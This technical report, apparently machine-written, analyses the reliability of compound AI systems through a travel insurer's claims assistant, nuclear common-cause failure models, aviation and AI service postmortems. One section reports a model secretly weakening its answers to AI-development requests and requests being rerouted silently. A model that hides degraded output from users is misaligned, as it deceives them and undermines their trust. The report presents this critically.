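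The insurer can use similar checks. An ordinary program that recalculates each payment will catch all of the third specialist's arithmetic errors, but it will accept €412 as the hotel cost if that is the amount it receives. Comparing the amount with the output of conventional text-recognition software might catch that mistake. Neither check will detect a limit on hotel costs that the insurer forgot to write down.

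Simple checks can catch failures that voting misses. In *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, three models made 11 errors in 45 attempts at 15 competition problems, and majority voting corrected none of them. In eight of the 11, a length limit had cut off the model's work, which a program can detect without checking the mathematics. Fifteen problems are too few to show how common such errors are.

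A check's independence from other checks can matter more than the share of errors it catches on its own. Suppose a second model catches 70% of errors. Adding a rule that catches half of the errors this model misses reduces the share missed from 30% to 15%. Adding a third model that also catches 70% on its own, but misses nine-tenths of those the second model missed, reduces it only to 27%.

People are also a different kind of check, but they don't always agree with one another. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers chose the same verdict on 266 of 400 pairs of answers (66.5%). In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, an individual rater matched the average of the others 51% to 73% of the time. These figures are for judgments of quality, where there may be no single right answer, so they don't show how often a clerk would miss a wrong amount on a hotel bill. The insurer could measure that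 by slipping bills with known errors into the clerk's work.

### Finding the part at fault

A system that records intermediate results gives developers more to examine after a failure than one that records only its final answer. Researchers have tested whether models can use these records to find the mistake that caused the failure, which they usually define as the earliest error whose correction would have made the whole task succeed.

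In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one agent correctly retrieves a table of films at step 12. Another overlooks a film at step 16, but the mistake doesn't show in the count until step 19, when the system reports five matching films instead of six. DeFA maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backward and forward through the map.

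Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the responsible agent 72.3% of the time and the exact step 52.7% of the time. When the same model read the whole record at once, it found the agent 62.5% of the time but the step only 17.9% of the time. DeFA did best among the eight methods tested.

It did better on Who&When Pro, finding the agent in 85.4% of cases and the step in 80.3%. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the researchers who built that collection inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the labels more certain, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

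How accurately a failure can be traced depends heavily on what the system records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), removing the agents' inputs and leaving only their outputs reduced accuracy from 62% to 51% for identifying the responsible agent and from 28% to 16% for identifying the step where the failure occurred. Organizing the record also helps. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2% on part of Who&When by turning the record into a graph that a model could explore.

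All these methods start with a run already known to have failed. If an alarm catches 70% of errors and a diagnostic tool traces 72% of errors to the right agent, the system detects and correctly attributes only about half of its errors, assuming that easily detected errors are no easier to trace than others.

The insurer's task is easier than most of these because its assistant follows a fixed sequence with three short intermediate results: an amount, a clause and a payment. A clerk can check them in order, and the first wrong one shows which specialist made the error, provided the log includes what each specialist received. The insurer can also have a second model produce each result independently. Amounts are easier to compare than whole letters, and if one model reads €142 and the other €412, the insurer knows that the error was in reading the bill.

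## Failure records from nuclear plants and aircraft

Comparing two models' outputs catches an error only if whatever caused it in one model doesn't cause the same error in the other. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with backup pumps and generators, which protect a reactor only if whatever disables one leaves another working. They use decades of failure reports to estimate how often backups fail from the same cause.

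### The beta factor

The simplest estimate is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a part's failures that also strike its duplicate. Suppose a pump fails to start on 1 in 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001) and β is 5%. Then 5% of its failures have a shared cause that disables both pumps. The other 95% affect each pump separately and coincide only by chance, so

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.0000509.

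Both pumps fail in about 5 of every 100,000 attempts, roughly fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The first term accounts for nearly all of that rate, so halving β almost halves it. A third identical pump would hardly help, because this model assumes that a shared cause disables every pump in the group.

That assumption is often too pessimistic. In 2006, a short circuit outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden sent a voltage surge into a reactor's electrical system. The reactor had four backup power units of the same design. Two shut down, and the other two kept working.

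### Alpha factors for larger groups

The alpha-factor model allows for such partial failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define the alpha factor for k parts as

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where m is the number of parts in the group and nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k of them failed from the same cause.

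Suppose the records for groups of three pumps contain 1,000 failure events. One pump failed in 970 of them, two failed in 20, and all three failed in 10, so α₁ is 97%, α₂ is 2% and α₃ is 1%. These events include 970 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 10 = 1,040 failures of individual pumps, or about 347 for each position in the group. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, the records must cover about 347,000 attempts.

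| Result, leaving out chance coincidences | Alpha-factor model | Beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| All three pumps fail | 2.9 in 100,000 | 6.7 in 100,000 |
| At least two pumps fail | 8.7 in 100,000 | 6.7 in 100,000 |

The beta-factor model gives the same answer in both rows because it treats every shared failure as a failure of all three pumps. It therefore overestimates the risk of failure for a system that needs only one working pump and underestimates it for a system that needs two. It would also underestimate the risk for a two-out-of-three vote among AI models, which needs two working models.

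For a pair of parts that always run together, one formula converts between the two models:

β = 2α₂ / (1 + α₂).

Beta is larger because a shared event is one event but counts as a failure of each part.

### Root causes and coupling factors

NUREG/CR-5485, the 1998 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidelines on modeling common-cause failures, distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it to several parts. Suppose a technician sets several valves wrongly on the same afternoon, working from the same instructions. The mistake is the root cause, and the shared maintenance is the coupling factor. Better training makes such mistakes rarer, while assigning the valves to different technicians on different days makes a mistake less likely to affect them all, even if mistakes stay as common.

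The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 included a failure of this kind. The emergency pumps that should have supplied the steam generators started, but no water arrived for eight minutes because a valve was closed on each of the two lines. Workers had apparently left both valves closed after a test. Plants can guard against this by testing one line at a time and having a second person confirm that each valve is open again.

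Parts can also share a design, as the backup power units at Forsmark did. The usual defense is diversity, meaning equipment that works differently or comes from another manufacturer. Engineers use filters and barriers to protect parts that share an environment from heat, dust or dirty cooling water, and they test equipment under harsher conditions than they expect. They avoid a shared location by putting duplicates in separate rooms or buildings, so that one fire or flood can't reach them all.

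A defense against one coupling factor may leave another in place. When the 2011 tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, only one of its 13 emergency diesel generators continued to supply power. That generator was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the seawater pumps that the wave had destroyed. Two other air-cooled generators were also undamaged, but they could not supply power because water had reached their electrical panels.

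Analysts therefore have to decide which parts to group together. NUREG/CR-5485 groups parts with a high potential to fail together, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The NRC acknowledges that uncertainty in this modeling can exaggerate the danger and distort decisions based on it.

### What the reactor records show

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the US database of common-cause failures (CCFs) for the NRC. According to its *CCF Parameter Estimates*, analysts search plants' event reports and equipment failure reports, and use only the most recent 15 years of data so that the results reflect current performance. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives the results for data through 2020. An update with data through 2025 was planned for 2026.

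For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 1.07%, which corresponds to a β of about 2.1% if both pumps always start together. By cause, α₂ is 1.52% for failures from design, manufacturing or installation, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for the environment. The overall α₂ is an average over all causes, weighted by how common each one is, and failures inside a single pump, such as wear, lower it.

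Analysts also take the type of equipment into account, starting from a general estimate for that type before looking at a particular component's records. Ma and colleagues found that these starting estimates were 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators than for all equipment together. The estimates were two to three times higher for strainers, which filter debris out of water, presumably because strainers in the same system filter the same water. Language models that all receive the same customer's message are more like strainers than pumps in this respect.

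The data are becoming scarce.

| Period | Common-cause events per year | Complete failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

This is good for safety, but it doesn't show that β has fallen, because failures of single parts may have become rarer too. It also makes β harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues warn that the present method may need to be replaced because there are too few failures. Over the whole period, only 69 of the 405 events were complete failures, in which the shared cause disabled every part in the group.

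### Scoring a design without failure data

Engineers who lack such records can use a checklist in part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They award points for defenses such as physical separation, diverse equipment, simple and proven designs, staff training and control of the environment, and the total determines β. For electronics that process sensor signals, β ranges from 0.5% for the best-defended designs to 5% for the worst, and for sensors and final elements such as valves, from 1% to 10%.

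The method gives extra credit for automatic tests that run often enough to find one failed part before the same cause disables the next. For example, heat may ruin two circuit boards hours apart. The standard also adjusts β for larger groups. With three parts, it halves β if the system needs only one to work and multiplies β by 1.5 if the system needs two.

These values rest largely on expert judgment. A company could write a similar checklist for language models, but nobody would know what β a given score implied until someone compared scores with measured failures. The IEC method covers only hardware.

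### How nuclear regulators treat software

Identical copies of a program contain identical faults, so physically separating them does not stop them from failing on the same input. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, told the NRC's commissioners that there was too little experience to reliably estimate the probability of such common-cause failures in digital systems. The policy paper, SECY-22-0076, proposed that plants instead use bounding assessments, in which an analyst assumes a probability that is almost certainly too high and calculates how much the risk to the plant would increase. For the most important equipment, NRC staff would not accept calculations that assumed a lower probability of failure because of better design techniques.

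The travel insurer can do the same with its checker. If it has no data on which errors the checker misses, it can assume the checker misses all of them. The 4.9% of letters that contain an error would then all go out. If the insurer can't accept that, it needs either evidence about the checker or a different kind of check.

The commissioners approved the proposal with changes in May 2023. The 1993 policy required a plant to have a second, diverse form of protection whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) lets the plant show instead that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure would add little risk. If it can't, and the risk is significant, it must provide the diverse protection. This can be a simpler system or an operator who has time to act, and it may perform a different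 function from the one that failed. The plant must document why the same cause is unlikely to disable both the original function and the diverse protection. It also needs control-room displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, unless it can justify another approach.

NRC staff review such designs using Branch Technical Position 7-19, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). It explains that testing is not enough because most digital systems are too complex for anyone to test fully or to know all the ways they can fail. Duplicated systems may be vulnerable to failing together if they have identical requirements, designs or software, or if they interact in ways that nobody has identified. Shared networks, controllers and power supplies make such interactions more likely. The guidance covers both failures to act and actions that a system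 takes when it shouldn't. For the insurer, these would be a valid claim that goes unpaid and a payment it doesn't owe.

The NRC has a method for scoring how diverse two digital systems are, but nobody has benchmarked it, and under the guidance a plant shouldn't rely on the score alone. The same caution applies to a company that judges the diversity of its AI systems by counting vendors.

The policy is still changing. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, would require designers of safety systems to address any common-cause failure that could defeat the system's function. The 1991 engineering standard in the current rules has no such clause. In November 2026 the agency published draft guidance meant to encourage digital upgrades. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital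 upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes wording that seemed to prevent plants from replacing reactor protection systems with digital ones without prior NRC approval. Plants would still have to assess software common-cause failure.

Better data may come eventually. In 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether operating experience could support estimates for digital systems. Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems that often share a name. In the first, redundant programs fail together, which a beta factor describes. In the second, a single digital failure disables several pieces of equipment that depend on it. They recommend representing those dependencies directly in the plant model.

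### Dissimilar flight computers

On modern airliners, computers translate the pilots' control inputs into commands for the control surfaces, so losing all of these computers at once could be fatal. DO-178C, the software standard that aviation regulators accept, requires more thorough development and testing for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Regulators don't ask for an estimate of the probability that the software will fail.

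Airbus and Boeing both use dissimilar computers, but in different ways. The Airbus A330 has three primary flight computers and two secondary ones that use different hardware and software. Each computer has two channels that run different programs. One channel calculates the command and the other monitors it. If they disagree, the computer stops controlling the affected control surface.

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three channels built around different processors. All nine channels run software from the same source code, compiled with a different compiler for each type of processor. Boeing originally planned to have separate teams write the software, but dropped the plan after the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that the answers were undermining their independence. The design therefore protects against faults in a processor or compiler,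 but not against a mistake in the source code.

In October 2008, a Qantas A330 cruising off Western Australia suddenly pitched nose-down twice, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to one of three units that supply air data, which had begun to send brief, false spikes in the angle at which the wing meets the air. The primary computers responded to such a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when that period ended, they could accept it as real.

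All three primary computers used this rule, so having three of them gave no protection. The secondary computers did not prevent the dives either, because they take over only when the primary ones drop out. The investigators knew of no other dive caused by the rule in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. Ordinary testing was very unlikely to find such a rare combination, although an engineer who thought of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have tested it in an afternoon. Airbus redesigned the rule.

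### Shared causes in the insurer's assistant

The insurer can look for coupling factors in its assistant as a nuclear analyst would, by asking what several parts have in common.

| Shared cause | How it could affect several parts | Coupling factor | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The clause specialist and the checker misread the same clause | Design | Build the checker from another base model, or use an ordinary program |
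| Training data | Old claims with a wrong count of hotel nights teach the payment specialist and the checker the same mistake | Design | Have clerks correct a sample of the data, and test with claims that no model learned from |
| Prompt | The instructions for all the models omit the limit on hotel costs | Instructions | Have someone else write the checker's instructions directly from the policy |
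| Router | A pet claim goes to the travel specialists, and every later step uses the wrong policy | Dependence on one part | Check the kind of claim against the customer's form |
| Host | An outage stops the specialists and the checker together | Location | Use a second host, or have clerks take over |
| Update | A new model version reads dates in another order in every step | Maintenance | Update one part at a time, rerun the tests and keep the old version ready |

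The insurer would notice an outage at once, but the other five causes can produce wrong letters without raising an alarm. They are also easy to fix only partly. If the insurer buys its checker from another company but copies the old instructions into it, the checker will still approve payments above the hotel limit. Fukushima had a similar problem, where some generators were undamaged but could not deliver power because their electrical panels had flooded.

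A beta factor suits the first three rows best, because in those cases a specialist and its checker are like two pumps that share a cause of failure. The router and the host are the other kind of dependency that Ma and colleagues describe, and the insurer can include them directly in its calculation. If the router misdirects 2% of claims, every later step on those claims starts from the wrong policy, whatever the value of β. The defense in the last row also works like the frequent tests in IEC 61508. If the insurer updates the payment specialist a week before the checker, the old checker has a week to expose an error introduced by the update.

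### A beta factor for two copies of a model

Bhardwaj and colleagues' figure for two copies of Mistral Small, which both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed, has the same form as α₂ for a pair of pumps. If the copies fail equally often,

β = 2 × 0.90 / (1 + 0.90) ≈ 0.95.

Their actual failure rates were close enough for this to be a good approximation. At β = 0.95, a second copy fails in about 19 of every 20 cases where the first fails. By comparison, the reactor records give a β of about 0.02 for pumps, and the worst score on the IEC checklist gives 0.10 for sensors and valves.

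The comparison with pumps somewhat overstates how closely the models' failures are linked, because β also counts failures that coincide by chance. Pumps fail so rarely that such coincidences hardly matter, but two completely independent models that each failed about 38% of the time, as these copies did, would have a β of 0.38. The copies that worked separately, whose overlap was 83%, have a β of 0.91. Pairing a copy with a different model lowers β to about 0.77, although that figure is rougher because the models may not have failed equally often.

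A company shouldn't apply any of these values to a specialist that fails on 1% of claims, because its few failures may have quite different causes. It can still use the same method, which is to count how often both fail among the cases where either does.

### Where the comparison with reactors and aircraft breaks down

Reactor risk estimates generally leave out sabotage, which plants address separately with fences, guards and limits on access. An insurer's models, however, face some customers who try to make them fail. Suppose one honest claim in 100,000 contains wording that misleads both the payment specialist and the checker. The insurer would hardly notice the cost. But a fraudster who discovers the wording can use it in every claim, and both models will fail each time. A β estimated from honest claims is almost no use for estimating this risk. Diversity can still help, because the fraudster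 has to find wording that misleads both models, but the insurer can measure how much it helps only by having people attack the two together.

Models also change much faster than pumps. The US estimates use 15 years of records because a pump in 2020 works much like one in 2006. The insurer may replace a model after a few months, and the company that hosts it may change it sooner. Even if a test finds no shared failures, the insurer needs about 300 failure events to say with 95% confidence that α₂ is below 1%. If two models each fail on 1% of claims and almost never together, collecting that many failures takes about 15,000 claims. Clerks have to work out the right answer for each claim, and an update to either model can make the result obsolete before they finish.

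## Failure records from AI services

Nobody keeps records of AI service failures as complete as the US records of reactor pump failures, but some operators have published accounts of what went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) is especially useful for judging routed systems because one of the three faults was a routing error.

### A month of misrouted requests

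Anthropic had set up separate servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. On August 5, some ordinary short requests began going to those servers by mistake, and the answers got worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

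About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect this many users. If the router had misdirected each message independently with a probability of 0.8%, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one error after about 45 messages. But the routing was "sticky", so after one misrouted message, the next ones usually went to the same wrong server. As a result, some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Sticky routing can also weaken the common safeguard of repeating a question and comparing the answers, because both answers may come from the same faulty server.

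Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers spot-check the results, and tries the change on a small group of servers. These checks did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The effect on average scores may also have been tiny. If a misrouted request is ten percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers overall accuracy by 0.08 points, and misrouting 16%, as in the worst hour, lowers it by 1.6. On a test of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 90%, chance alone typically moves the score by about one point, so a tester could easily have missed even the larger drop. With a log of which kind of server handled each request, engineers could have found the error without judging any answers.

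### Overlapping faults

Two more faults appeared in late August.

| Fault | Began | Claude models affected | Typical symptom | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-input servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | September 4 |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | September 2 |
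| Compiler bug in the step that picks the next token | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Likely words dropped from consideration | September 4 |

The second fault was what engineers call a common-cause failure, because one wrong setting damaged the output of three models. A company that had one Claude model write and another check would have had little protection if both ran on the affected servers. In this case, using a different host would have helped more than using a different Claude model. Buying the same models through Amazon or Google would have avoided the second and third faults entirely. It would also have avoided most of the misrouting, which peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

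A workaround had hidden the third fault for months. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next token from consideration, and they added the workaround. In August they corrected what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in how precisely different steps stored numbers, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

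Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Complaints jumped on August 29, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. They deployed the first fix for the routing error 30 days after it began, and the fix was still rolling out to Amazon's service when Anthropic published its postmortem. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, shows that the company closed the incident on September 17.

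Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy tests. It promised more sensitive ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's best-known routing failure happened when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT used a router, which the company called the autoswitcher, to send each question either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length before answering. The router broke and was out of service for much of launch day. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He promised to adjust how the router decided, show users which model was answering, and make it easier to request reasoning manually.

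Altman did not give a cause, but his description suggests that too many questions went to the fast model, which would have answered them fluently without raising an error. Millions of people were trying the product that day, so the drop in quality was easy to see in aggregate. An insurer processing a few hundred claims a day with a similar system might have taken longer to notice.

OpenAI has since removed most of this kind of routing. The Decoder reported that it soon added manual "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of the free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes this change to cost. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), automatic switching became an option in a settings menu for paying users in March 2026 and ended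 for the Plus and Pro plans in September. Business customers can still turn it on, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT still changes models for safety reasons and when some users reach a usage limit.

This retreat is weak evidence that routers are unreliable, because cost, speed and users' preferences could each explain it. But it does shift risk to users. On a Plus plan, a hard question now gets a fast answer unless the user chooses otherwise, and nothing corrects a user who misjudges the difficulty.

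The release notes also describe an error that did not involve the router. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 and accidentally shortened it for a third, "Extended". It restored Extended's thinking time 25 days later. The model's name stayed the same, so a record of which model answered would not have revealed the change.

### Requests flagged as risky

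OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding routing by risk while OpenAI was giving up routing by difficulty. In February 2026, OpenAI began sending suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, and that legitimate work could be flagged. At first, OpenAI told users about the switch only in a test version of one Codex program.

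In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News thread, an anonymous subscriber reported that the model suddenly became slower and felt different, then posted an entry from the program's logs that named GPT-5.2. The subscriber said it happened again after they verified their identity, which was supposed to restore access. A complaint in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also mentions false alarms. These posts show that silent switches happened, but not how many.

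Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) reported would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. After protests, the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. It explained in the statement, which Willison quotes, that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses.

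Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people asking would be harmless. By August, a smaller screening model was switching these questions to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the screening model cut biology-related switches by about 85% in tests. By the company's later standard, most of the earlier switches were unnecessary. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for the ones it misses.

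The current rules create less obvious problems for compound systems. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that files, web pages and stored memories can trigger a switch to a weaker model, as well as the user's own words. In Anthropic's apps, a notice appears and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Businesses using the programming interface must set up any fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns 200, the standard web code for success, along with a reason for stopping. If the insurer's software checks only the code, it will treat a blocked claim as a finished one.

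Fallbacks can also undo the benefit of using different models. Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 both send flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Suppose the insurer runs a specialist on Fable 5 and its checker on Opus 5.5, with the same fallbacks as in Anthropic's apps. A claim that includes a detailed virology report could trigger both fallbacks, and Opus 5 would then check its own work. This should be rare, since both models accept everyday health questions, but a test on ordinary claims would not reveal it.

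### Outages at shared suppliers

Models from different companies can also become unavailable at the same time. On November 18, 2025, many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude because both depended on Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for much of the web. A database change had made a file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system too large for its software to load, which crashed the software. Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours. Buying from both OpenAI and Anthropic protects a company from a fault in either one's models, but if requests to both pass through the same supplier, that supplier is still a coupling factor.

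A second provider helps when the fault lies with only one. On March 5, 2026, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had trouble with GPT-5.3-Codex for about 18 minutes. GitHub's *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026) attributes the problem to the company's upstream provider and reports errors in about 30% of requests. The other models in Copilot kept working, so users could switch.

### What 150 incident reports contain

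Individual postmortems don't show which problems are common. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents and sorted them into 23 failure modes. They took 97 from the public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build compound systems. The other 53 were anonymized reports from a few companies.

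Every incident in Paul and Nandy's collection had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented root cause, and have either affected users or alerted the engineer on duty. They left out cloud outages unless the system's design had made them worse, so the collection can't show how often shared suppliers cause failures.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
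| Retrieval of documents | 38 | A search index no longer matches the model that queries it |
| Generation of text | 31 | A model invents facts when it receives irrelevant documents |
| Software tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up every other request |
| Coordination of steps | 28 | A failed step repeats endlessly |
| Connections between parts | 24 | Two parts encode the same text differently |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing all its health checks. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's search index with a new model, but the system kept using the old model to encode users' questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search step still returned the usual number of documents, and the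 system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

Some of the failure accounts need more checking. Paul and Nandy describe a threshold of 0.85 that became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs, which made an equality test fail and dropped 23% of the results. But Python and TypeScript normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format in which those two values are identical, so the test would not have failed for that reason.

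None of the 15 failure modes they name is a router choosing the wrong model. Routers may seldom cause incidents. Or a poor choice of model may rarely lead to a report with a documented root cause, because it produces a plausible answer and no error.

### The 71% faster recovery

Paul and Nandy also report that combining three or more safeguards cut the average recovery time by 71%, from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes. They measured this on a six-component test system they built, not from the 150 incidents. They introduced 23 faults into the system, one for each failure mode, and ran each 100 times with and without each safeguard.

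The safeguards are sensible. One required an average similarity of at least 0.62 before search results were passed to the model that writes the answer. It would have flagged the mismatched index at once. Such checks caught 73% of the silent failures in the test, but added a median of 120 milliseconds per request.

Paul and Nandy used monitoring alone as the comparison, without even the automatic retries that many companies use, and they acknowledge that this baseline is weak. The recovery times are also hard to reconcile with the incident reports. Real silent failures took days to notice, yet the test system recovered in under half an hour without any safeguards. Either the test started timing after detection or its faults were much easier to spot, so the result is poor evidence of how quickly a company would recover from a fault that nobody has noticed.

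### Incident reports and agent records

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley examined traces, the step-by-step records of agents working on set tasks. The paper's first version covered five software frameworks and about 150 tasks, and a later version has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of results. People developed the list by reading about 150 traces, and a language model then labeled the larger collection.

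The human coders at Berkeley reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Paul and Nandy reached 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. High agreement shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but the failures they were given may not be typical.

The Berkeley researchers know how many runs they started and which failed, so they can calculate failure rates, though only for their chosen tasks and frameworks. Their traces can show that one agent ignored another's message, but not how long an operator would take to notice, or what happens when a search index goes out of date after months of use. Incident reports cover those problems, but nobody knows how many requests the affected systems handled without trouble, or how many failures went unreported.

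Unreported failures distort even the percentages. Suppose a group of companies has 100 crashes and 300 silent failures. If they document every crash but only a third of the silent failures, their reports will contain 100 of each, and silent failures will seem to make up half the total instead of three-quarters. The average detection time of 4.2 days is also distorted, because it excludes failures that nobody has detected yet. Requiring a documented root cause removes more cases. For example, Anthropic suspected that the compiler bug had affected Sonnet 4 but could never reproduce it there.

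The 150 incidents also don't show whether compound systems fail more often than single models, because all of them involved at least two AI components. Paul and Nandy cite a study by Yu and colleagues (2026) that traced 45.7% of 705 user-reported failures with open DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models to the surrounding software and infrastructure. A company that replaces its specialist models with one large model will therefore still have to monitor many of the same things.

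## What reliability can be claimed for the whole system

An insurer that has tested each of its models separately can multiply their success rates to estimate how often a letter comes out right, but only if the models fail independently. Without that assumption, the tests still guarantee a minimum success rate, which can be almost as high as the estimate or too low to be useful, depending on how good the models are.

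### What tests of the parts guarantee

Suppose a system has m parts in series and each succeeds with probability p. The share of requests on which at least one part fails can't be larger than the sum of the parts' failure rates, and it equals that sum if no two parts ever fail on the same request. The system's reliability is therefore at least

1 − m(1 − p),

or zero if this number is negative. It is at most p, which is its value if all the parts fail on exactly the same requests.

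| Parts in series | Guaranteed minimum | If failures are independent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 99% | 96% | 96.1% | 99% |
| Five at 99% (the insurer's assistant) | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| Four at 90% | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
| Four at 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |

When a system needs every part to work, an insurer can estimate its reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of the parts. If the parts are highly reliable, this estimate can be only slightly too high, even if their failures are not independent. For four parts that each work 75% of the time, multiplying gives about 32%, but the test results are also compatible with a system that never works, because each part could fail on a different quarter of the inputs.

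The minimum holds even if each part works from the previous part's output, because the first part to fail on any request had correct input. But each part's tests have to use inputs like those it will receive in the system. The software that connects the parts also counts as a part, and in Kasnesis and colleagues' home-automation system it caused silent failures.

Testing parts separately does not show how much redundancy improves reliability. If two models each fail on 1% of requests, they could both fail on anywhere from 0% to 1% of requests. Similarly, a checker that caught 90% of the errors in a standard test may miss every error that the insurer's specialists make.

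Testing the parts can also take more work than testing the whole. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant gets at most 5% of letters wrong before checking, the insurer needs to run 59 claims through it without an error. To reach the same conclusion from five separate tests, the insurer has to show that each part fails at most 1% of the time. All five results must hold at once, so each needs 99% confidence, which takes 459 cases without an error per part, or 2,295 in total.

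### How far testing can go

A system that fails on a share q of requests passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound holds even if the parts' failures are correlated, because the tests count only the system's final results.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Time at 300 claims a day |
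|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 27 years |

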